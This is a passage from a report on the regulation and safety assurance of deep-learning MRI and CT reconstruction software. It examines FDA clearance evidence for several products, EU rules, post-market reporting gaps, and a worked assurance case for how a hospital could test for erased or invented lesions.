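GE also states that the network introduces no new risks, warnings or limitations. That may be fair for noise and streaks, but it's harder to accept for false detail. GE says both methods use phantom and clinical data, but a deep network can learn far more from them than a statistical noise model can, including what anatomy usually looks like.

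The MRI example dates from December 2025, when the FDA (2025) cleared a new version of AIR Recon DL, a GE network that removes noise and ringing (false ripples beside sharp edges). The new version also corrects phase errors when the scanner combines several images into one, as it does in diffusion MRI, which measures how freely water moves through tissue. The new version's predicate was the previous version, which was already a neural network.

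GE tested signal-to-noise ratio, sharpness and the visibility of faint objects on phantoms. It also ran a test closer to one for erased lesions, inserting small, faint synthetic objects into the raw data of four brain scans before reconstruction and then measuring them in the images. Their contrast stayed about the same as with the older version, and their contrast relative to the noise improved. This test is good but very small. It covers objects that the scanner has recorded but provides little evidence about ones that lie mostly in the null space. Measuring the brightness of an object at a known position also doesn't establish that a reader would find it.

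One radiologist did the clinical assessment of image quality, reviewing 34 existing datasets of the breast, liver, brain, spine and pelvis, some of which showed cancer. The radiologist judged the images excellent in all of them. Repeated scans of six volunteers showed that the diffusion measurements were about as repeatable as before.

According to Innolitics, the predicate had been tested in a larger study, in which three radiologists compared its images with conventional reconstructions for 133 cases from ten sites. Lesions were at least as easy to see with the network in 123 of the 124 cases with disease. With one exception in 124, the true rate of such exceptions could be almost 4% at the 95% confidence level. A lesion that is harder to see isn't necessarily missed, but this result bears more directly on the risk than any other figure in the file, even though it describes the old version.

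### SubtleHD: enhancing a finished image

Subtle Medical's SubtleHD for CT is an image-space tool, so it has no access to the raw data. The FDA dates its clearance decision 15 May 2026. Imaging Technology News' *Subtle Medical Gets FDA Clearance for CT Image Enhancement Software* (2026) reports that the company announced the clearance on 10 June.

The FDA's public summary (2026) is more detailed than GE's from 2019. Subtle Medical used three phantoms, one of them digital, with simulated lesions 1 to 10 mm across. In every task, the detectability index d′ had to be at least as high as in the unenhanced image, and it was higher. Noise fell, and CT numbers stayed within 5 Hounsfield units of the original.

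All these measurements used images from filtered back-projection. The summary includes a warning of "unknown performance" for images from iterative or learned reconstruction. This is a large gap because the product's stated use covers any make or model of CT scanner, and manufacturers have sold iterative methods since 2009. The reader study included such images, but only in a mixed set.

In that study, radiologists viewed the original and enhanced images from 270 past cases side by side. They rated diagnostic usefulness from 1 to 5 and artefacts on a three-point scale. The pass criterion for artefacts was that the software must not introduce any that could affect diagnosis "in any image". The reported result, an average score of 2 or better, can't establish that the software met this criterion. If 1 means a harmful artefact and 3 means none, then 135 images with a harmful artefact and 135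 without would average exactly 2, though nothing suggests that the real results looked like this.

The best safeguard is a sentence in the device description advising radiologists to read the enhanced image alongside the original. Hospitals can do this because the software keeps the original, but a busy radiologist may not open both.

Other makers have asked the FDA to clear combinations of networks. Hall (2026) reports that SwiftMR, an MRI enhancement program, may now run on images that a scanner manufacturer's own network has already processed. Its maker reports that this shortened brain scans that already used AIR Recon DL by six minutes at one facility. The second network receives only the first network's output, so it can't restore a lesion that the first network erased, and it may sharpen a false lesion in that output.

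### Images of a kind that nobody acquired

NextMR generates a 3D image of the bone from a routine MRI scan of the lower spine in under a minute, according to *MRI2CT Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Imaging Platform* (Imaging Technology News, 7 October 2026). Surgeons normally get such an image from CT. Its maker, MRI2CT, wants to replace that extra scan, and its radiation, with what it calls an MRI-only workflow through to surgery.

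Dense bone gives very little signal in ordinary MRI, and no MRI scan measures X-ray attenuation, so the network has to infer the bone from the surrounding tissue and its training examples. A residual check is impossible because there are no X-ray data to compare against. The radiologist can compare the result with the original MRI, but the original doesn't show bone in the same way, which is the reason for using the software.

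The most detailed public evidence on this kind of software concerns a similar product, BoneMRI. Innolitics describes a comparison of an earlier version with aligned CT scans of 193 patients. The bone surface had to be within 1 mm of its position on CT on average, and the radiodensity of bone within 55 Hounsfield units. The test rightly used real CT scans of the same patients, but an average over a surface can hide a large local error that a surgeon placing a screw beside a nerve needs to know about. If 99% of the surface is off by 0.5 mm and 1% is off by 5 mm, the mean error is about 0.55 mm, and the software passes easily.

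The FDA (2026) has published the maker's final summary for a new version, submitted in August 2026. This version also produces synthetic T1 images, a standard MRI contrast, from a scan made with different settings. The pixel-score thresholds were low. In and around bone, the minimum average PSNR was 17.3 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of 14% of peak brightness. High scores were unlikely because two separate scans never match exactly, but a threshold this low can't ensure that a small lesion is preserved.

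The reader study is more persuasive. Three radiologists read synthetic and conventional images of 59 patients in blinded sessions, with a month between the diagnostic readings. The two kinds of image would count as interchangeable if the synthetic ones did no more than 10 percentage points worse. The differences across broad disease categories ranged from −1.1 to +0.6 points, and the confidence intervals stayed within the limit. Of the four products in the table below, this is the only one whose summary describes blinded diagnosis from each kind of image. Even so, an error that occurs in 1% of patients has a 55% chance of appearing in none of the 59.

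| Product | Compared with | Patient images that readers assessed | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE CT network, 2019 | GE's iterative method, same raw data | 60 cases | 9, three per case |
| AIR Recon DL update, 2025 | Previous version in the measurements | 34 datasets | 1 |
| SubtleHD for CT, 2026 | Original image, side by side | 270 cases | Number not given |
| BoneMRI's synthetic T1, 2026 | Conventional T1 image | 59 cases | 3 |

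BoneMRI's label excludes the diagnosis and monitoring of tumours. This is sensible, since a network that has learned what healthy bone looks like might draw an intact surface across a tumour. But the exclusion works only if someone suspects the tumour, and a patient with back pain may have a spinal metastasis that nobody knows about. The label's warning about replacing CT has also become weaker. In 2022, according to Innolitics, it was that the images were not intended to replace CT images. The current label states that they don't replace CT "in general" and then lists what they can show.

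The maker of software that cleans up an existing image should have to show that it preserves the lesions visible in the original. A synthetic image needs more evidence, so the maker should compare it with the real scan it replaces, in patients with fractures, tumours, earlier surgery and unusual anatomy, and report the largest local errors as well as the average. If surgeons will use the synthetic image to plan operations, some of them should plan from it alone, and a panel with the real CT should judge whether those plans would have been safe.

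### Software that changes after clearance

A software update can change a network, and a full 510(k) for every retraining would be slow. The FDA therefore lets the maker include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission, which describes future changes, the tests each must pass and an assessment of the risks. The maker can then release a covered change without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Changes outside the plan may still need one. The FDA's guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final, and this version dates from August 2025.

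BoneMRI has such a plan. It allows the maker to retrain the network on more data, add scanner types and extend the synthetic T1 images to more of the body. Each new version must be locked before release, pass the existing tests and meet the existing criteria. Users get notice before installation. SubtleHD for CT has no authorised plan.

Requiring updates to pass the old tests keeps average performance from slipping, but it can't catch new kinds of error that those tests don't measure. An update could improve bone surfaces on average, erase a rare fracture from the image, and still pass. Advance notice of updates therefore matters, particularly to a hospital that compares a patient's scans over several years.

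A second document, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers the whole life of an AI device, from design to monitoring after sale. It was still a draft in July 2026. It includes an example of a model card, a short public description of what a model does, which data its makers used and how well it performed. A hospital could learn from a reconstruction model's card how many training patients had the disease it is looking for. But the recommendations aren't binding, and the FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

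Generative models may eventually get their own rules. The FDA published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and is taking comments until 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper is neither guidance nor policy. The discussion paper covers devices in which generative methods are integral to the output, which seems to include a diffusion model that reconstructs scans. An unrolled network trained on squared error probably wouldn't count, although it can erase a lesion just as thoroughly. Rules that depend on the type of network could therefore miss some networks that erase lesions.

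### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts devices in four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Reconstruction software that is part of a scanner takes the scanner's class, which is IIa for MRI and IIb for CT because CT uses ionising radiation. Independent software that informs diagnosis is at least IIa. It is IIb if a wrong decision could lead to serious harm or surgery, and III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. Software for planning spinal operations could therefore be regulated more strictly than software that removes noise.

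An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the maker's evidence for devices in class IIa and above. The maker writes a clinical evaluation and keeps it up to date with data collected after sale. The maker can use data from an equivalent device, but must show that the two are technically, biologically and clinically similar and that it has sufficient access to the other device's data. The regulation sets no minimum number of patients and requires no specific test for hallucinations. It requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so outsiders can often learn more about a reconstruction product from its American file than from its European one.

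The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. This rule covers nearly all reconstruction networks. Makers will have to use relevant and sufficiently representative data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and tell users about the system's accuracy and limits. The data requirement could significantly affect networks trained mainly on healthy volunteers.

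These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 set a new date of 2 August 2028 for medical devices, which the Act covers through existing product-safety law. The new date for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, is 2 December 2027.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws. The high-risk duties would then no longer apply directly to these devices, and the Commission would write requirements into the device rules instead. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to this. Until they decide, makers have to prepare for duties that might end up in the device rules.

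### Recalls and missing incident reports

Clearance rests on limited evidence, so what happens after sale matters a great deal. In a research letter of August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. The FDA had by then authorised well over a thousand AI devices. Reuters reports that about 78 of the recalls (43%) came less than a year after authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices under similar rules.

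Early recalls suggest that testing before sale misses faults that show up quickly in use. But the recall figures can't be used to derive a hallucination rate, because they cover all kinds of AI devices and Reuters doesn't count reconstruction separately. A recall can also concern a cable or a software crash, and many recalls end with a correction while the product stays on sale.

Incident reports are even harder to interpret. According to Reuters, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury involving a navigation system for sinus surgery before the maker added AI, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. The reports are unconfirmed and don't establish causes, and the company denies any link to the AI. Still, a surgeon tends to notice when an instrument is in the wrong place. In another report, ultrasound software allegedly mislabeled parts of a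 fetus, an error that a trained user can see on the screen.

When reconstruction software erases a lesion and leaves a clean image, the radiologist sees no error to report. The error gets reported only if the patient has another scan, and someone notices the disagreement, suspects the software rather than a change in the disease, and files a report. Suppose 20% of affected patients have another scan soon enough, and readers notice half of the discrepancies, suspect the reconstruction in a fifth of those, and report one in ten of the cases they suspect. Then 1,000 hallucinations would lead to two reports. These figures are invented, but they aren't wildly pessimistic. The metastases described earlier, which disappeared on the AI scan and returned on the next one, were noticed because the patient had standard scans before and after the AI scan.

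American law doesn't close this gap. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they can choose whether to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. If a radiologist catches a false lesion before it leads to an injury, the hospital probably doesn't have to report it. False lesions are also more likely to reach the database than erased ones, because a suspicious finding usually leads to more tests, while a normal-looking scan often leads to none.

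### The case for the present route, and against it

The strongest practical argument for the 510(k) is that the products work well enough for hospitals to keep buying them. GE HealthCare (2026) reports more than 10,000 deep-learning MRI installations and has sold such products since 2020. Shorter scans give patients less time to move and let hospitals scan more people. In CT, better reconstruction can allow a lower dose. Delaying a good product therefore also does harm, which incident databases don't record.

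Large trials for every version would also be expensive, and few makers could run them. To show with 95% confidence that a harmful error occurs in fewer than one patient in 1,000, a maker would need about 3,000 patients without a single case. If the error affects only people with small metastases, the maker would need about 3,000 of those patients.

Long use is weak evidence about errors that users rarely discover, however. It is also evidence about older products. GE now advertises scan-time reductions of up to 86% compared with full sampling for its Sonic DL family. That is about a sevenfold acceleration, well beyond the two- to fourfold range in which radiologists have judged hallucinations to be probably rare. Meanwhile, five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency has lost key staff and is struggling to keep up with AI submissions. (The health department said that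 it is trying to expand capacity.)

There are options between the present files and a trial of 3,000 patients. GE already had 60 CT cases, two reconstructions of each and nine radiologists, but it asked only how good the images looked. It could have chosen cases whose small lesions other scans or later examinations had confirmed, had the radiologists mark every lesion in each version separately, and published the misses and false alarms. Asari and colleagues did much the same with 47 patients and three readers. A study of that size can't exclude rare errors, but it would have tested whether readers still found the lesions and cost little more than the study GE ran.

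## Building the safety argument for one system

Clearance allows a maker to sell a reconstruction product to many hospitals. Each hospital still has to decide whether the product is safe on its own scanners, for its own patients and at the speed it plans to use. The aerospace, rail and nuclear industries make such decisions with an assurance case, also called a safety case.

### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

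An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts: a claim about the system, evidence, an argument that connects the two, and the context and assumptions under which the argument holds.

The argument that links the evidence to the claim is easy to overlook. Suppose a hospital claims that its method erases no lesions, and offers as evidence that every image has a residual of zero. The evidence may be true, but it doesn't support the claim, because erasing a lesion that lies in the null space doesn't change the residual. A careful safety case also states how the claim could still be false.

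Paterson and colleagues divide the work into six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, checking the data, training the network, verifying it and deploying it. Their worked example is a network that recognises road signs for a self-driving car. A hospital that buys a reconstruction network can't do all of this itself, because makers rarely disclose their training data or loss function. Anything the maker won't disclose adds to the remaining doubt about whether the network is safe.

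NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) adapts the method to medicine. It advises makers to identify the hazards first, with clinicians' help. It also warns that a system can perform well on average and still be unsafe, since the test data may contain few cases of rare conditions. The maker and the hospital should also agree who will monitor the software and who will manage changes to it.

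### Stating the decision and the limits

The hospital in this example is invented, as are its patients, targets and scan times. It wants to replace a 20-minute brain MRI, made up of four 5-minute sequences, with a fourfold-accelerated scan that takes 5 minutes in total.

The safety argument starts from the decision the image informs. Here, neurologists use the scan to decide whether an adult with persistent headaches needs further tests for a brain tumour. The hospital's neuroradiologists agree that the smallest lesion that would change this decision is 4 mm across.

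Mandel, Hiremath and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Reconstruction Techniques for Accelerated Brain MRI Scans*, studied whether a learned reconstruction can preserve diagnostic quality at up to fourfold acceleration. An assurance case needs a more specific target, because a scan can be good enough to show a 2 cm tumour and too poor to show a 4 mm one. The hospital's first attempt at a claim is:

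> The reconstruction adds or removes a lesion of 4 mm or more in fewer than one in 1,000 adults with headaches, when they are scanned on our two 3-tesla scanners with the four listed sequences, fourfold acceleration, medium denoising and the current software version.

Each limit in the claim excludes something that could change the error rate. Children are one example. *Evaluation of T2W FLAIR MR image quality* (2024) reports that makers train these networks mostly or entirely on adults. The study tested a product on 50 children but excluded those who were under two, needed sedation or had had brain surgery. A children's hospital would therefore need its own claim, and the study would support only part of it.

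The denoising setting matters too. White, Shur and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative image quality metrics enable resource-efficient quality control*, tested Siemens's Deep Resolve on rectal scans at the Royal Marsden, a London cancer hospital. When they raised the denoising from medium to high for 20 patients, two radiologists rated the images as less noisy, and their ratings of overall quality didn't change significantly. But one found the layers of the rectal wall harder to tell apart, and the other found the wall less sharp. If a technician later chooses the higher setting because the images look cleaner, the hospital's evidence from the lower setting no longer applies.

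The acceleration factor needs a fixed upper limit for the same reason. Physicists at Oulu University Hospital in Finland have tested a commercial product to find where it stops working well. Velling, Brix and colleagues (2025) describe this aim in a conference poster. The invented hospital keeps the standard scan for patients or settings outside its limits.

### Phantoms and inserted lesions

Acceptance testing, the check a hospital makes before it uses new equipment on patients, usually starts with a phantom. The American College of Radiology (ACR) requires a qualified medical physicist or MR scientist to do the testing. In Britain, the medicines and devices regulator strongly advises hospitals to have an MR physicist test new scanners independently of the manufacturer, according to CUH, the Cambridge hospital trust. *DSC Perfusion MRI Artefact Reduction Strategies* (2025) gives the Dutch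 physicists' recommendation to scan a phantom every two weeks after installation, then about once a month once the baseline is clear. Physicists should also repeat the scan after maintenance, which can include software updates.

The ACR's phantom is a plastic cylinder of salt solution with test patterns inside, including groups of holes around 1 mm wide. For accreditation, a clinic scans it twice with settings the ACR specifies and twice with its own routine brain protocols. ACR's *Large/Medium Phantom Testing*, revised in February 2026, bans learned reconstruction from the two scans with ACR settings. The ban makes sense for testing the scanner, because a denoising network could hide a failing coil. The clinic's routine protocols may include the network, so those scans are the ones relevant to the hospital's claim.

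Physicists also use phantoms to test learned reconstruction. *Deep learning “super resolution” versus iterative reconstruction* (Leon, Fabri and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compare a Canon CT network with an iterative method. For MRI, *Evaluating Machine Learning-Based MRI Reconstruction Using Digital Image Quality Phantoms* (2024) describes simulated phantoms that measure properties such as resolution and the visibility of faint objects, which PSNR and SSIM often miss. But a network could reproduce a phantom accurately and still erase a small tumour in a patient, and White and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether phantom measurements are suitable for networks trained on scans of people.

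Inserting simulated lesions tests the claim more directly. The hospital takes raw data from 300 patients who have had both the standard and the fast scan, simulates the signal of a 4 mm lesion and adds it to both sets of data. The simulation uses the forward model of each scan, so it adds only what the scanner would have recorded. If most of the lesion lies in the null space of the fast scan, it will be faint or absent in the fast image, as a real one would be. Readers then search both images without knowing which patients have an inserted lesion. The number of lesions they miss on the standard images is the baseline for judging the fast scan.

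GE did a smaller test of this kind with four brain scans. This kind of test requires access to the raw data and the maker's reconstruction software, and a hospital may have to negotiate that access before it buys the product. The results also depend on how realistic the lesions are, since real tumours have irregular edges and can distort the tissue around them.

### What 3,000 paired scans can show

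Doneva (2023), in *Opportunities, Challenges & Trends in Characterizing the Quality & Reliability*, lists common questions about learned reconstruction, including whether it would add or remove structure and whether its artefacts would look like disease. Paired scans can answer these questions for real patients. Each patient has the standard and the accelerated scan in one visit, in random order so that neither type is always second, when patients are more restless. Different readers report the two scans, and a panel investigates each disagreement using the other sequences and later examinations.

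If a harmful error has probability p for each patient, the chance of seeing none in n independent patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no errors in 3,000 patients, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. A single error raises it to about 1 in 630, and the hospital would need about 4,750 patients in total to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the patients are independent and that the panel finds every error. Three thousand slices from 100 patients don't count as 3,000 cases. If the panel finds only half of the errors, the limit doubles to about 1 in 500.

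The hospital's claim also has a flaw. If 1% of its patients have a tumour, 3,000 patients include only about 30 with one. A network could erase 9% of all tumours and still cause an error in only 0.09% of patients, which would satisfy the claim. Even if it erased none of the 30, the upper limit for patients with tumours would be 9.5%. The hospital therefore splits its claim in two:

- The reconstruction adds a lesion in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients without one.
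- It removes a lesion in fewer than 1 in 100 patients who have one.

The second part needs about 300 patients with tumours and no erasures. The hospital would have to scan about 30,000 patients with headaches to find that many, so it invites patients with known small tumours who are returning for follow-up. Treatment may have changed how their tumours look, and the hospital includes this in the remaining doubt. The 300 inserted lesions support the same claim, but the hospital shouldn't count the two groups together as 600 real tumours.

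Several hospitals could share the work. In north-west England, the NHS paid for acceleration software on 47 MRI scanners (Jackson and Hutton, *Rapid implementation of MR AAT in NHS North West England*). If each scanner had contributed 64 paired scans, the region would have had 3,008. But the software came from at least three manufacturers, so the pooled result would have been an average over different systems and could have masked one bad product.

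### How many positive findings are false

Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 can matter a great deal when the disease is rare. Suppose that 1% of patients have the tumour, readers find 90% of those tumours, and the reconstruction creates a convincing false tumour in 0.1% of healthy patients. Among 100,000 patients, readers report 900 of the 1,000 real tumours and 99 false ones. Reconstruction errors alone therefore make about one positive finding in ten false, and readers' ordinary false alarms add to that.

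The share changes with the patients:

| Patients with a tumour | Real tumours found per 100,000 patients | Invented tumours | Share of these findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| 1% | 900 | 99 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 53% |

So the same network could be acceptable in a cancer clinic and misleading in a programme that screens healthy people. This is another reason to specify in the claim which patients it covers.

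A perfect result in 3,000 paired scans wouldn't rule out the situation in the middle row, because the upper limit on the error rate would still be 0.1%. The hospital therefore needs a rule that nobody operates on the basis of an accelerated image alone. If a second sequence confirms 90% of real tumours and 5% of invented ones, and its errors are independent of the first scan's, it will confirm 810 real tumours and 5 invented ones, so only 0.6% of the confirmed findings will be false. The other 90 real tumours will still be unconfirmed, so those patients also need follow-up.

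### When to stop

The hospital decides before the trial what would end it. One option is to stop at the first harmful error that the panel traces to the reconstruction. This rule is strict, because even a good system with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of failing a 3,000-patient trial. Allowing one error in a trial of 4,750 patients gives the same upper limit on the error rate and reduces that chance to about 8%.

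After a failure, the hospital should lower the acceleration or get a corrected version before running a new trial. If it just restarted the count with the same system, the system would eventually pass by luck given enough attempts, because even with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 it has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 patients without an error.

A hospital also needs to decide who can switch the software off during routine use. A practice parameter that the ACR wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine recommends this. The ACR's council approved the document this year, and ACR (2026) calls it the first of its kind. The document also advises practices to agree on performance targets before testing, record the version of every AI tool and retrain staff after each new version. But its scope excludes AI for image reconstruction, even though one passage gives medical physicists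 a part in checking it, so a hospital can borrow these recommendations but can't treat them as a standard for accelerated MRI.

### Labels, raw data and a conventional image

The hospital labels every enhanced image with the product name, software version, acceleration factor and denoising setting. The label has to appear on screen as well as in the file, and stay with the image when it goes to another hospital. The case for labels rests on examples such as the disappearing metastases, not on a trial showing that labels reduce mistakes.

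The hospital also keeps the raw measurements and makes a conventional reconstruction from them, which takes no extra scanner time. This image will be noisier and can't show anything in the null space, but a radiologist can use it to check whether the network has removed something that the scanner recorded.

Storage is affordable. A sequence with 30 slices, 320 × 320 samples per slice and 20 coils takes up about 490 megabytes at 8 bytes per sample. Fourfold acceleration cuts this to about 123 megabytes. Four accelerated sequences from each of 10,000 patients would fill about 5 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk, though the hospital would also need a backup and privacy controls.

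Stored raw data can be used to imitate the effects of a software update without bringing patients back. White and colleagues saved the raw data immediately after each examination and later reconstructed 20 patients' scans with different settings for this purpose.

### Checking the software over time

Many hospitals leave quality checks to the manufacturer's service team. *Reproducibility and quality assurance in MRI* (2025) warns that these checks may be ineffective after major software or hardware updates, and that artefacts from AI reconstruction are increasingly hard for people to see.

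White and colleagues developed a practical alternative. They established the normal range of PSNR, SSIM and other scores by comparing accelerated and standard scans of 50 patients. To monitor each scanner, they add one standard sequence to the scan of the first suitable patient each month. A score more than two standard deviations from the mean triggers a warning. The physicists then inspect the data if that score is more than three standard deviations away, if two scores in a row are more than two away, or if four in a row are more than one away.

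The scores that compare the accelerated image with the standard one all responded to at least some of the altered settings. Scores calculated from the accelerated image alone did much worse, and two of the three never triggered an inspection. Among eight later patients, SSIM gave one warning, which White and colleagues attribute to movement. If scores follow a normal distribution, testing four scanners once a month will produce about two warnings a year for each score, even if nothing has changed.

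Monthly tests can also be slow to detect a change. If an update shifts the average score by two standard deviations, each test has about a 50% chance of falling outside the two-standard-deviation limit. On one scanner, getting two such results in a row would take six months on average. The hospital should therefore run several paired scans as soon as it installs an update.

The charts detect changes in overall processing, but White and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can't identify a hallucination. They calculated the scores only for the central ninth of each image, and erasing a small lesion barely changes SSIM anyway. Monthly paired scans also can't establish a rate for rare errors, since a scanner with one paired scan a month would need 250 years to reach 3,000.

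The invented hospital therefore adds an audit based on its stored data. Before using a new version on patients, physicists run it on the raw data from all 300 patients with known tumours and on the scans with inserted lesions. Radiologists then examine every known lesion and the places where the old and new images differ most. If the update also changes how the scanner collects data, the stored data can't test it fully, so the hospital needs new paired scans.

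### Which steps have evidence behind them

Some of these steps are already routine, while others are only proposals for this use:

| Step | Present support | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom tests | Established practice for scanners | May not suit networks trained on people |
| Inserted lesions | Small tests by makers and researchers | Real lesions are more varied |
| Paired scans | Common in studies | Usually too few for rare errors |
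| Control charts | Tested by White and colleagues at one hospital | Can't identify a false or missing lesion |
| Labels | Proposed, with case reports in favour | Readers may ignore them |
| Raw-data audit after updates | White and colleagues simulated updates this way | Not tested as a way to find hallucinations |
| Stopping at a set number of harmful errors | Standard statistics, proposed here for hospitals | Depends on finding the errors |

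The assurance case is also a proposal. Other industries have long used assurance cases, but their experience doesn't show that one would reduce missed tumours in an MRI department. A more modest advantage of an assurance case is that it lets a doctor see which parts of the hospital's claim have good evidence and which don't.

### The price of checking

Routine monitoring adds little time or cost. At the Royal Marsden, the extra sequence takes about 6 minutes for one patient per scanner each month, while the accelerated protocol saves about 20 minutes in every examination. *Economic costing of evaluating, deploying and monitoring an artificial intelligence-based reconstruction* (2026) estimates the cost of introducing the same kind of software for rectal MRI in the NHS. The initial evaluation cost £15,023. Faster scans could then save £3,437 a month, so the hospital would recover its costs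 in 4.4 months. With quality-control scans, the saving would fall to £2,636 a month and recovering the costs would take about six months.

If radiologists judged the quality-control scans instead of a computer, the monthly saving would fall by only another £95. The extra cost seems well worth it, since the automatic scores can't identify hallucinations.

The large trial needs much more scanner time. Adding a 20-minute standard scan for each of 3,000 patients takes 1,000 hours, as much as the new protocol saves on 4,000 patients. The hospital could have used those hours to give another 3,000 people the standard scan. If 1% of them had a tumour, the trial would delay about 30 diagnoses.

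Refusing to accelerate scans has disadvantages too. Jackson's *Rapid multi-vendor AAT implementation to increase imaging capacity* describes a programme in north-west England with the aim of increasing MRI capacity by at least 10%. In Oulu, learned reconstruction reduced scanning time even though the hospital had one fewer scanner, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Study finds cost, time gains with DL reconstruction for MRI*, which GE Healthcare sponsors. Longer scans also give patients more time to move and blur the image.

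A second CT scan would expose the patient to more radiation, so a hospital can instead reconstruct the same raw data with both methods. It can also simulate a lower dose by adding noise to a full-dose scan, which is less realistic than a true low-dose scan but puts no patient at risk.

For MRI, a less time-consuming compromise is to accelerate three of the four sequences and keep one standard sequence for every patient. The invented hospital's examination would then take 8.75 minutes, compared with 5 if all four were accelerated and 20 originally. If the standard sequence were the one that shows small tumours best, radiologists could check doubtful findings against an image that hadn't gone through the network. They might also notice a tumour that the network had erased from the other images.
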